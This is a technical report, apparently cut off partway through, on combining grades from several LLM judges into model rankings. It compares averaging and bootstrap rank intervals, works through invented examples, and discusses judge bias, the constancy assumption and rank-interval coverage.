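# Ranking AI Models with Several LLM Judges: How Averaging, the Bootstrap, Bradley-Terry and Bayesian Posteriors Compare

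## The task: ranking models from several judges' grades, and two ways to mark the result

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other language models, called candidates. Researchers and developers use LLM judges mainly for answers that a program cannot mark, such as a proof in several parts or clinical reasoning written in prose. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which this report calls the simplex study, takes a consensus vote of several human experts as the gold standard for such answers, but notes that such a vote is often too expensive to use at scale. The study compares several ways of turning judges' grades into a ranking of candidates.

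A simple program can misgrade even short factual answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) checked whether a model's answer contained the exact text of the reference answer. They found that this check unfairly marked down the Command models of their own company, Cohere. Those models tended to write Canadian or British English, while the answer key gave dates in the American format. A language model can ignore such differences when grading. It can score an answer by itself, score it with a reference answer alongside, or pick the better of two answers.

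In early 2024 the usual judge was a single large model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Verga and colleagues objected that a model tends to favour its own outputs and that GPT-4 was expensive. They proposed a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model graded every answer independently. They combined right-or-wrong grades by majority vote. They averaged scores from 1 to 5, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no clear majority. They credited Li and colleagues, who had combined several large judges on pairwise comparisons in 2023, and Voorhees, who had described pooling human annotators' judgments in 1998.

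To test the panel, Verga and colleagues compared its ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orderings, was 0.778 for the panel and 0.667 for GPT-4 alone. Ties aside, the panel put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the users did, and GPT-4 about 83%. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while users ranked it fourth. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

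The evidence that a panel is more accurate is weaker than those figures suggest. GPT-3.5, the best single member of the panel, reached 0.730 by itself. On one of three question-answering datasets, Haiku alone agreed with human graders slightly more often than the whole panel did. On another, adding an instruction not to overthink to the prompt closed most of GPT-4's deficit. The remaining argument for a panel is practical. No single judge was best everywhere, and someone without human grades cannot know which judge to pick. A panel spreads that risk, though less than its size suggests if its members share errors, as Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

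An aggregator is a rule that combines several judges' grades of the same answers into one ranking of the models. Averaging is a common choice, according to *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on panels that compare answers in pairs. A usable aggregator also has to report how certain the ranking is, because a buyer choosing between the models in third and fourth place needs to know whether the grades show a real difference between them.

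### Notation and the confusion matrix

Let K be the number of candidates, J the number of judges and n the number of questions. Each judge grades every answer on a scale with M levels, such as wrong and right for M = 2, or very bad to very good for M = 5. Two judges, 19 candidates and 200 questions produce 7,600 grades.

Each grade is an estimate of a true score that nobody observes. A candidate's quality is its average true score over all the questions the benchmark could draw, and the true ranking orders the candidates by that average. The aggregator has to estimate this ranking from the judges' grades alone.

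A judge's confusion matrix is a table that describes how its grades differ from the true scores. For each true score, it gives the probability that the judge assigns each possible score. These probabilities add up to 1, so with M possible scores the matrix has M(M − 1) free parameters, which is 2 for right-or-wrong grading and 20 for a five-point scale.

With two levels the matrix comes down to the share r of right answers that the judge passes and the share w of wrong answers that it passes. Medical statisticians call r the sensitivity of a test and 1 − w its specificity. If a candidate answers a share a of all questions correctly, the judge can be expected to pass

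a × r + (1 − a) × w

of its answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this formula with a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its pass rate equals 0.3 + 0.6a. It flatters any candidate whose accuracy is below 0.75 and is too harsh on any candidate above that point. It also shrinks differences, because a gap of 10 percentage points in accuracy becomes a gap of 6 points in pass rate. The order of the candidates survives, however, provided the same r and w apply to all of them.

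That proviso is called constancy. It assumes that a judge's confusion matrix is the same for every candidate, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. If two judges grade 19 candidates on three levels, their confusion matrices have 228 free numbers when each judge has a separate matrix for each candidate, but only 12 under constancy.

Real judges can violate the assumption by a wide margin. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on multiple-choice answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. Fiedler used the answer key to measure the judges' error rates separately for each candidate. On engineering questions, Mistral Large passed about 36% of Gemma 3 12B's wrong answers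 and 20% of Qwen 2.5 7B's.

In biology the unevenness was large enough to reverse the ranking. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, at 76.6% against 71.8%, but the judge Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. This was mostly because Mistral Large passed only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. Favouritism towards a judge's own family does not explain the reversal, because Gemma 4 31B, which is from the same family as Gemma 3, also ranked Qwen higher.

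### A worked example

A small invented case with K = 4, J = 2 and M = 2 is enough to show how aggregators differ. Candidates A, B, C and D have true accuracies of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. Judge 1 passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which candidate wrote them. Judge 2 is stricter and passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, except that it passes 60% of C's wrong answers. This could happen if, for instance, C's confident writing misleads the judge.

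| Candidate | True accuracy | True rank | Expected pass rate, judge 1 | Expected pass rate, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.65 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.60 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The formula above gives judge 1's pass rate for A as 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the other pass rates are calculated the same way. Judge 2's pass rate for C is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.72, but it would be only 0.56 if judge 2 graded C like the other candidates. Judge 1 therefore ranks the four candidates in the true order, A, B, C, D, while judge 2 ranks them C, A, B, D.

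The table gives expected pass rates, which the judges' actual rates approach as n grows. An aggregator uses the actual rates from a finite set of questions and has no access to the columns for true accuracy and true rank.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Sampling uncertainty comes from having a finite set of questions. On 100 questions, judge 1's pass rate for A will typically miss 0.72 by 4 or 5 percentage points, which is more than the 3 points that separate A from B. On 10,000 questions, it will typically miss by less than half a point. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it.

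Judge-quality uncertainty is uncertainty about how accurate and even-handed the judges are, and adding questions does not remove it. In the example, judge 2 wrongly prefers C to A by 10 points. If the errors in the two pass rates are independent, judge 2 will rank A above C by luck in about one in fifteen samples of 100 questions. With 10,000 questions this almost never happens, so a larger benchmark makes judge 2's mistake look more certain.

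The judges' disagreement about C also doesn't let an aggregator spot the mistake. Suppose that judge 2 is even-handed and passes 20% of C's wrong answers, as it does for the other candidates. Its pass rate of 0.72 then implies that C is right about 87% of the time, which makes C the best of the four. Judge 1's pass rate of 0.66 fits this account if judge 1 passes only about 72% of C's right answers instead of 90%, which would be no stranger than what Fiedler measured in biology. If the two judges err independently on any given answer, the share of C's answers that both pass is 50.4% under either account. The grades would then look identical in every respect, but C is third under one account and first under the other.

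Settling the matter requires information from outside the grades. Human labels on a sample of answers would be enough, since they show directly how often each judge errs on each candidate's work. Without labels, we have to make an assumption about the judges, and aggregators differ mostly in which assumption they use and whether that assumption is explicit. Vossler and colleagues observe that common practice treats the judges as perfectly accurate and allows only for sampling error.

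They call sampling uncertainty aleatoric and judge-quality uncertainty epistemic, following the usual terms in statistics. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) instead uses "aleatoric" for disagreement among human experts about an answer. Collecting more labels does not remove that disagreement, whereas sampling error shrinks as data accumulate.

### Rank correlation

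To test an aggregator on real models, researchers need a ranking to treat as true. They build this reference ranking from answer keys, human ratings or reference solutions, keep it from the aggregator, and then compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure for the comparison; benchmarks as different as *CARES* (2025), on the safety of medical models, and *LexRubric* (2026), on legal tasks, both use it. For each candidate, take the difference d between its rank in the one list and its rank in the other. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

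ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences over all K candidates. It equals 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give values around 0.

Judge 2's order in the worked example is C, A, B, D. A and B are each one place too low, C is two places too high, and D is in the right place. The squared differences for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 4 and 0, which add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Judge 1's order matches the true order, so its ρ is 1.

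Kendall's tau counts pairs of candidates instead. It takes the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, subtracts the number that appear in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. For judge 2, this gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. When candidates tie, researchers often use a variant called tau-b, as *LexRubric* does.

Because Spearman's formula squares the differences, one candidate far out of place lowers ρ much more than many candidates slightly out of place. If we swap each neighbouring pair in a ranking of 20 candidates, first with second, third with fourth and so on, every candidate is in the wrong position, but ρ is still 0.985.

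### Rank intervals and coverage

A rank interval is the range of ranks a method gives a candidate, such as "between second and fifth". It usually has a nominal level, most often 95%, which is how often such intervals should contain the true rank. Coverage is how often they actually contain it. In a test on real models, coverage is the share of candidates whose reference rank lies inside their interval. A method whose 95% intervals have 60% coverage is overconfident. High coverage is easy to get with wide intervals, since an interval from 1 to K always contains the reference rank.

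Some methods give only a ranking, without intervals. Each rank is in effect an interval of zero width, so a method's coverage is its exact-match rate, the share of candidates it places at exactly their reference rank.

Two methods can produce the same order and still differ in coverage. For example, both might return judge 2's order for the four candidates, but one gives only ranks while the other also gives intervals.

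| Candidate | Reference rank | Rank from both methods | Interval, method without intervals | Interval, method with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 only | 1 to 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 only | 2 to 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 only | 1 to 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 only | 4 only |

The correlation is 0.4 with or without intervals, because it depends only on the order. Bare ranks are right only for D, so their coverage is 25%. The intervals contain all four reference ranks, a coverage of 100%, because they allow more than one rank for A, B and C, whose order the grades do not settle. Real models show the same pattern. On one set of science questions in the simplex study, plain averages and averages with bootstrap intervals both had a correlation of 0.922, but coverage was 13% for plain averages and 56% with the intervals.

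In simulations, "coverage" has a slightly different meaning. The researcher sets the true value, generates artificial data many times, and calculates how often the interval contains that value. Lee and colleagues did this for the accuracy of a single model, using a judge with the same error rates as judge 1. They tried 21 accuracies from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 repetitions, each with 1,000 test questions. The usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate had coverage near zero at all but a few accuracies.

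For example, Judge 1 passes 54% of Candidate D's answers, but D's true accuracy is 40%. With 1,000 questions, the interval runs from about 51% to 57%. It accounts only for random variation in which questions are sampled, so a longer test would narrow it around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues also built an interval that corrects for the judge's error rates and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them from 200 answers with known labels. Its coverage stayed close to 95% at every accuracy they tried.

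## Simple averaging: when the mean score gives the right order

The simplest aggregator takes the mean of all the grades that a candidate received and sorts the candidates by that mean. If s(i, j, k) is the grade that judge j gives to candidate k's answer to question i, the mean score of candidate k is

m(k) = (1 / nJ) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j, k),

with the sums running over all n questions and all J judges. In right-or-wrong grading, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the mean score is the candidate's pass rate averaged over the judges.

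For a single judge, the mean does well against more elaborate rules. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to the same 500 instructions. It ranked the systems from each judge's scores by mean, median, win rate and a Bradley-Terry model, and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Six of the ten judge models that came closest to Chatbot Arena did so with the mean.

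In the worked example, the two judges' expected pass rates average 0.67 for A, 0.64 for B, 0.69 for C and 0.49 for D, which gives the order C, A, B, D. Judge 2 alone gives the same order, so adding the more even-handed judge 1 does not change it. Spearman's coefficient is still 0.4, and only D is at its true rank.

### Equal weights

The formula gives every judge the same weight, although judges can differ widely in quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) checked the rankings of five judges against human votes, after each judge had compared answers by nine systems in about 4,000 pairings. Kendall's tau was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two others and 0.167 for the fifth. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges each reversed 2 and the worst reversed 15. A majority vote, which also counts every judge equally, scored 0.778, lower than the two best judges. Size and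 price would have been poor guides to the weights, since the cheap models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the voters more closely than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet did. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model estimate a weight for each judge from the grades themselves.

Even with equal weights, a judge whose scores are more spread out can have more influence on the ranking. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on grading research-level mathematics, the GPT-OSS judges used most of the 1-to-10 scale, while the Qwen judges gave nearly everything a score close to 10. If one judge gives two candidates average scores of 9.8 and 9.6, and another gives them 5 and 6, the means are 7.4 and 7.8. The second candidate ranks first, as it does for the judge with the wider spread. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same spread would even out their influence, but if a judge's small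 score differences are mostly noise, it would also amplify that noise.

### Which errors cancel

Averaging also relies on the judges' errors cancelling out. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers have largely assumed that LLM judges are neutral and interchangeable, and that their quirks cancel out with enough data.

Random errors on individual answers average out as the number of questions grows. A judge's general strictness does not affect the comparison between candidates, because it lowers all their scores together. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well language models recognise names, GPT-5.1 was a stricter judge than the models from the Gemini and Claude families. Recognition rates were lower under GPT-5.1 for every group of names, but the order of the groups was the same under all three judges.

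Averaging dilutes a judge's leniency towards one particular candidate but does not cancel it. Judge 2's leniency adds 16 percentage points to C's pass rate from that judge, and so 8 points to C's mean over two judges. If we add judges identical to judge 1, who don't share judge 2's leniency towards C, A overtakes C once the panel has three members, but B overtakes C only once it has six.

Real judges can share such a weakness. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges put Qwen ahead of the more accurate Gemma 3, so averaging their pass rates still puts Qwen first, with about 80% against about 68% for Gemma 3. In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate, but both judges put Qwen ahead by about 4 points.

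### Two score levels: why a weak judge can be enough

Under certain conditions, the mean provably gives the right order. Vossler and colleagues establish this in the first part of their Theorem 1. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, that constancy holds, and that the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones, so r > w. We can then write the expected pass rate of a candidate with accuracy a as

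w + (r − w) × a.

Under constancy, w and r − w are the same for every candidate. Since r − w is positive, a more accurate candidate has a higher expected pass rate. Therefore, given enough questions, sorting by pass rate gives the same order as sorting by accuracy.

The proof extends to several judges, because their mean behaves like the pass rate from one composite judge whose r and w are the averages of the individual values. In the worked example, the composite judge passes 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, except for C, where it passes 45% of wrong answers. Without that exception, C's mean would be 0.61 instead of 0.69, and the order would be correct. The proof requires r > w only for the composite judge, so a panel can include a judge that passes wrong answers more often than right ones, as long as the other judges outweigh it.

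The proof does not require the judge to be good. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, put the effect of a poor judge in one formula:

gap in pass rates = (r − w) × gap in true accuracy.

This makes r − w, known as Youden's index, a better guide than accuracy to how useful a judge is for ranking. Collot and colleagues illustrate this with two judges that look for policy violations, which made up 8.3% of the test set. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless answers. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, because most answers were harmless. But it preserves only 49% of the true gap between two models, while the first preserves 61%.

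Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. Suppose A and B have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65, and we want to rank A above B with 95% probability. If the errors in the two pass rates are independent, a perfect judge needs about 470 questions and judge 1 about 1,250. A judge that passes 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones needs about 54,000.

The theorem gives the order of the candidates but not their true accuracies. Judge 1 gives A a pass rate of 0.72, but a perfect judge would give the same pass rate to a candidate with an accuracy of 0.72, so the pass rate alone does not determine A's accuracy. Adding judges does not generally solve this problem. Vossler and colleagues note an exception when a judge passes every answer from one candidate and none from another, because constancy then implies that the judge is perfect.

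### How much depends on constancy

Vossler and colleagues also work out when a single judge without constancy preserves the order of two candidates, whatever their accuracies. The judge must pass the better candidate's right answers at least as often as the worse candidate's right answers, and the same must hold for their wrong answers. It must also pass the better candidate's right answers more often than the worse candidate's wrong answers. The gap in pass rates is linear in the two accuracies, so it is enough to check three extremes: both candidates always wrong, both always right, and the better one always right while the worse one is always wrong. These cases give the three requirements, apart from some extra conditions for ties.

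Judge 2 fails this test because it passes 60% of C's wrong answers and only 20% of A's. The mean can still rank two models correctly when a judge fails the test, if the true gap between them is large enough. In the worked example, C overtakes B in the mean only if judge 2 passes more than 35% of C's wrong answers, and overtakes A only if it passes more than 50%. The lower threshold is realistic, since on Fiedler's engineering questions Mistral Large's pass rates for the two models' wrong answers differed by 16 points, just over the 15 that C needs to overtake B.

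Constancy can fail even if the judge has no preference for any candidate. One model's wrong answers may be near misses with a single faulty step, while another's are plainly absurd. Most judges will pass more of the near misses, so w will differ between the two models. Vossler and colleagues expect judges to be more consistent on objective tasks that are easy to score, but those tasks least need an LLM judge.

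A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether constancy holds. Gera and colleagues point out that a judge that makes few mistakes can still misplace a system if those mistakes favour it. A mediocre judge can rank well if its mistakes fall evenly across systems. In their data, the judges that were best at choosing between individual answers on another benchmark, RewardBench, were not always the best at ranking systems.

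A judge can also get the gap between two models right without treating them alike. On Fiedler's law questions, Gemma 3 was 2.6 points more accurate than Qwen, and Mistral Large, as judge, gave it a pass rate 2.5 points higher. Yet r − w was only 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.18 for Qwen. With values that low, the gap in pass rates would have been less than half a point if the judge had treated both models alike. Fiedler attributes the accurate result to coincidence, since the judge overestimated both models by nearly the same amount.

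### When the judges are also candidates

Developers often want to rank the same models that they use as judges. A model may favour its own answers, and perhaps those of related models. In the simplex study, on the conversation benchmark MTBench, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the top score to 48 answers by the older Claude v1 and 40 by GPT-4, while GPT-4o mini gave it to 50 answers by each. This is only a mild sign of favouritism, but it is reason enough to leave out self-grading. Vossler and colleagues went further in their experiments by not letting judges grade any model from their own family.

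Leaving out these grades creates a problem for the plain mean, because the candidates no longer all have the same judges. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are themselves candidates, with true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65, and compete with E and F, whose true accuracies are 0.60 and 0.40. Both judges have the same error rates as before, but judge 2's now apply to every candidate.

| Candidate | True accuracy | Pass rate from judge 1 | Pass rate from judge 2 | Mean of available grades | Position relative to E and F |
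|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.70 | none | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.50 |
| Judge 2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | none | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The mean puts judge 2 first only because judge 1, the more lenient judge, graded it. The second part of Theorem 1 avoids this by measuring every candidate against two that both judges have graded, here F, set at 0, and E, set at 1. Judge 2's scores place judge 1 at (0.62 − 0.44) / (0.56 − 0.44) = 1.5, and judge 1's scores place judge 2 at (0.69 − 0.54) / (0.66 − 0.54) = 1.25. The true accuracies give the same positions, (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 1.5 for judge 1 and (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 1.25 for judge 2.

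The method works because subtracting F's pass rate removes w, and dividing by the gap between E and F removes r − w. Converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit using the freezing and boiling points of water works similarly. The method needs at least four candidates, including two judges that can grade each other and two others that serve as fixed points. The fixed points must differ in true accuracy, preferably by a lot, because dividing by a small gap magnifies sampling error. Each judge must also treat all candidates other than itself alike, a weaker condition that Vossler and colleagues call "moderate constancy".

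### Three score levels: an even-handed judge can reverse the order

With three or more score levels, constancy is no longer enough. Imagine a scale on which 1 is wrong, 2 is partly right and 3 is right. Candidate X always earns a true score of 2. Candidate Y earns a 1 in 45% of cases and a 3 in the other 55%, so its true mean is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.10. Y is therefore slightly better than X. One judge grades both candidates with the same confusion matrix:

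| True score | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The judge gives X a mean of 2.55 and Y a mean of 2.10, which reverses the true order. This happens because the judge scores partly right answers generously and all of X's answers are partly right, not because it favours X itself.

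A candidate's mean grade is the average of the numbers in the table's last column, weighted by how often the candidate earns each true score. The mean grade orders every possible pair of candidates correctly only if these numbers are evenly spaced, so that going from a true score of 1 to 2 adds as much to the grade as going from 2 to 3. Here the first step adds 1.55 and the second only 0.45. Right-or-wrong grading has two levels and therefore only one step, so this problem cannot arise.

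Even with uneven spacing, the mean gives the right order if the average grade rises with the true score and one candidate is better throughout, with at least as many answers scoring 2 or more and at least as many scoring 3. X and Y do not meet the second condition, because Y has more 3s but also more 1s. Many comparisons between a cautious model and a more erratic one will have the same pattern.

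Merging the levels into pass and fail afterwards does not help. If only a 3 counts as a pass, the judge passes 60% of X's answers and 55% of Y's, although none of X's answers deserve a 3. Constancy held for the three levels but fails after merging, because the judge passes 60% of X's failing answers, which are all 2s, and none of Y's, which are all 1s.

### Why more judges do not settle it

No other aggregator can reliably recover the true order from the shares of 1s, 2s and 3s either, because another explanation predicts the same shares for each candidate. The judge could be perfect, and X's true scores could be 1 in 5% of cases, 2 in 35% and 3 in 60%. X would then be better than Y, with a mean of 2.55 against 2.10. Both explanations satisfy constancy. In both, the judge gives the lowest score less often as the true score rises, which is how Vossler and colleagues extend the condition r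 > w to more levels. No number of questions would be enough to tell the two explanations apart from the shares alone.

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. For a panel of any size, suppose first that X really has the mixed scores. Then suppose instead that X always earns a 2, and that each judge grades a true 2 the way it graded a true 1 in the first case 5% of the time, a true 2 35% of the time, and a true 3 60% of the time. Every judge gives X the same share of each grade in both cases, and Y's grades don't change.

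Theorem 2 of the simplex study proves that, with three or more levels and any number of judges, there are candidates whose order the judges' grade shares cannot determine. The proof starts with two candidates that have the same true mean but a different mix of scores, such as one with slightly more 1s and 3s and another with slightly more 2s. With their grades held fixed, a very slight change to the judge's confusion matrix in one direction implies that the first candidate is better, and the opposite change implies that the second is. The problem can therefore also arise with judges less odd than the one in the table.

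Despite the theorem, the order may be clear under any reasonable view of the judges if one candidate receives almost only 1s and another almost only 3s. The theorem uses only each judge's separate grade shares, not how often judges agree on the same answer, which can carry extra information. Two perfect judges would always agree, whereas two judges with the confusion matrix above would give X's answers the same grade only 48.5% of the time if they erred independently. But judges also agree when they make the same mistakes, and Vossler and colleagues think correlated grades are likely because language models learn from similar data. The plain mean does not use agreement in any case.

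Pairwise grading has a similar limitation. If a judge prefers longer answers, its choices reveal only the sum of each answer's quality and length bonus. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined 48 sets of real judge comparisons and found that every assumed size of the bonus fitted the data equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Researchers can test for such a bias with a few trusted labels or by showing the judge the same content in different forms.

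### A rank without an interval

The plain mean gives an order but no measure of its uncertainty. Lee and colleagues note that evaluations with LLM judges typically report a single score without a confidence interval, so ranks based on those scores have no intervals either.

In the worked example, the mean ranks C first, 2 points ahead of A, and D last, 15 points behind B. With 100 questions, the sampling error in the gap between C and A is about 5 points, so a second set of questions could easily reverse them, while D would very probably stay last. The ranking C, A, B, D doesn't show that D's place is more certain than C's.

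## The bootstrap: putting rank intervals around the average

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one set of questions to another, using only the set at hand. It treats the benchmark's n questions as a stand-in for all the questions it could have included, and draws new samples from them. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter proposed this kind of resampling in 1996 for league tables of institutions such as health providers. According to *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020), the OECD has used a similar procedure to give each country a "range of ranks" in PISA, its international tests of school pupils.

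### The procedure

For the average of several judges' grades, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n questions at random from the n questions in the benchmark, with replacement. Some questions will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. For every question drawn, take all its grades, from every judge and for every candidate.
3. Calculate each candidate's mean from these grades and rank the candidates.
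4. Repeat the first three steps many times, say 1,000, and record every candidate's rank each time.
5. For each candidate, sort the recorded ranks and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The ranks that remain form its 95% interval.

The procedure needs no new answers or grades, so it costs almost nothing beyond the original evaluation.

Suppose the two judges in the worked example grade 100 questions and the mean scores equal their expected values: 0.69 for C, 0.67 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.49 for D. The standard error of the gap between A and C is then about 5.2 percentage points, if the judges err independently and the candidates do not tend to do badly on the same questions. C leads A by only 2 points, so A overtakes C in about 35% of the resamples. A comes first in about 31% of the resamples, second in 44% and third in 25%, which gives it a rank interval of 1 to 3. B and C also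 get intervals of 1 to 3. D comes last in more than 99% of the resamples, so its interval contains only rank 4.

Each of the four intervals contains its model's true rank. The means put A, B and C in the wrong order, but the bootstrap shows that 100 questions are too few to separate them.

### Why whole questions

Step 2 keeps all the grades for a question together because they are related in two ways. First, two judges tend to agree about the same answer, since both usually pass it if it is right. A second judge's grade therefore adds less information than a grade for a new answer would. Resampling every grade separately would ignore this and give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 5.2 for the gap between A and C, as if the benchmark had 24% more questions.

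Second, a hard question lowers every candidate's score. This makes the gap between two candidates more stable than their separate means suggest. The formula that Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, use for the standard error (SE) of a gap shows the effect:

SE² = variance of A's mean + variance of C's mean − 2 × their covariance.

If A's and C's scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their gap falls from 5.2 to 3.7 points. Separate resampling also ignores this correlation, which makes the intervals too wide. This error and the previous one have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Resampling whole questions avoids both errors without having to estimate the correlations.

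Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, argue for separate resampling in some problems. One of their examples ranks 6,319 genes using only 30 observations. Their argument relies on having many items to rank and only weak dependence between them. A typical benchmark has hundreds of questions but at most a few dozen candidates, and differences in question difficulty can make the dependence between candidates strong.

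### Resampling the judges as well

We could also draw the judges with replacement, treating them as a sample of all the judges we might have used. With two judges, a quarter of the resamples would use only judge 1, a quarter only judge 2, and half would use both.

This helps in the worked example, but only because judge 1 is even-handed. Even with a very large number of questions, the rank intervals would be 1 to 2 for A, 2 to 3 for B, 1 to 3 for C and 4 only for D, so they would cover all four true ranks. In Fiedler's biology test, by contrast, both judges put the less accurate model first, so every possible draw of judges would give the same wrong order.

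Two judges also provide very little information about judges in general. Judge 1 puts A 6 points ahead of C, and judge 2 puts A 10 points behind. The usual 95% interval for the average of two such measurements is −2 points plus or minus 102, which includes every possible gap. The bootstrap interval doesn't show this uncertainty because no resample can give a gap outside the range of the two judges' results.

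### More questions, lower coverage

The next table shows how the intervals in the worked example change as the number of questions grows. The bootstrap resamples only the questions, and the means equal their expected values in every row.

| Questions | Standard error of the gap between A and C | A (true rank 1) | B (true rank 2) | C (true rank 3) | D (true rank 4) | True ranks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
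| 100 | 5.2 points | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 4 only | 4 of 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 4 only | 3 of 4 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 points | 1 to 2 | 3 only | 1 to 2 | 4 only | 2 of 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2 only | 3 only | 1 only | 4 only | 1 of 4 |

With 10,000 questions, C's lead over A is nearly four standard errors, and A overtakes C in fewer than one resample in 10,000. Each interval has shrunk to a single rank, and the resulting order is wrong. Coverage is now 25%, the same as for the plain mean without intervals.

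The bootstrap correctly estimates that another 10,000 questions, graded by the same two judges, would almost certainly give the same order. But judge 2's leniency towards C is in the original grades and therefore in every resample. The bootstrap measures only sampling uncertainty, so a larger benchmark would increase confidence in the wrong order.

If judge 2 treated C like the other candidates, the intervals with 10,000 questions would shrink to the correct ranks. They are just as narrow when judge 2 treats C differently, so their width does not show which case applies. In the simplex study's tests on real models, the bootstrap's 95% intervals usually contained far fewer than 95% of the reference ranks.

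### Why near ties cause trouble

Bootstrapping ranks is difficult even when the judges are perfect. A candidate's mean changes gradually as its grades change, but its rank stays the same until its mean passes another candidate's, and then it jumps by a whole place. If several candidates are almost equally good, a little luck decides their ranks.

Hall and Miller illustrate the problem with five equally good candidates. Over many fresh samples, each candidate's rank would average 3, with a variance of 2. Suppose that in our one sample, the first candidate's mean is one standard error too high and the other four are exactly right. The bootstrap then gives the first candidate an average rank of 1.95, with a variance of 1.4. The candidate's lead is due to luck, but the bootstrap treats it as real and also understates how much the rank would vary across fresh samples.

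The same luck shifts an ordinary interval for a mean along with the estimate, but the interval is still wide enough to contain the true mean 95% of the time. A rank interval shifts too, and it also narrows when a lucky candidate is near the top, because that candidate has few places left to rise.

Mogstad and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals can have very low coverage. They define a candidate's rank as one plus the number of candidates that are strictly better, so equally good candidates all have rank 1 if no others are better. Consider a one-sided 95% interval, which runs from the best plausible rank down to last place. It contains rank 1 only if the candidate comes first in at least 5% of the resamples. With two equally good candidates, this happens 95% of the time. With more, the candidate has to compete with the luckiest of the others, which tends to be luckier the more there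 are, so coverage falls below 95% and approaches zero as the number of candidates grows. For 20 equally good candidates, the inequality in their proof puts coverage below about 67%.

Two models are seldom exactly equal, but near ties have a similar effect. A tie is near when the gap is small compared with its sampling error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. A and B are 3 points apart in the mean, which is a near tie with 100 questions but a clear difference with 10,000. More questions therefore reduce the near-tie problem but worsen the effect of a biased judge.

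### Three remedies

One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m questions in each resample, where m is smaller than n. Hall and Miller tried it on a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, based on the share of final exams in which pupils earned a credit. The standard bootstrap gave intervals more than 14 places wide on average. With resamples 35.5% as large as the original data, the intervals were 58% longer on average, and the widest included 81% of all possible ranks. Hall and Miller regard these longer intervals as more accurate. However, the method depends on a good choice of m, and it can still fail if some gaps are neither clearly large nor clearly negligible.

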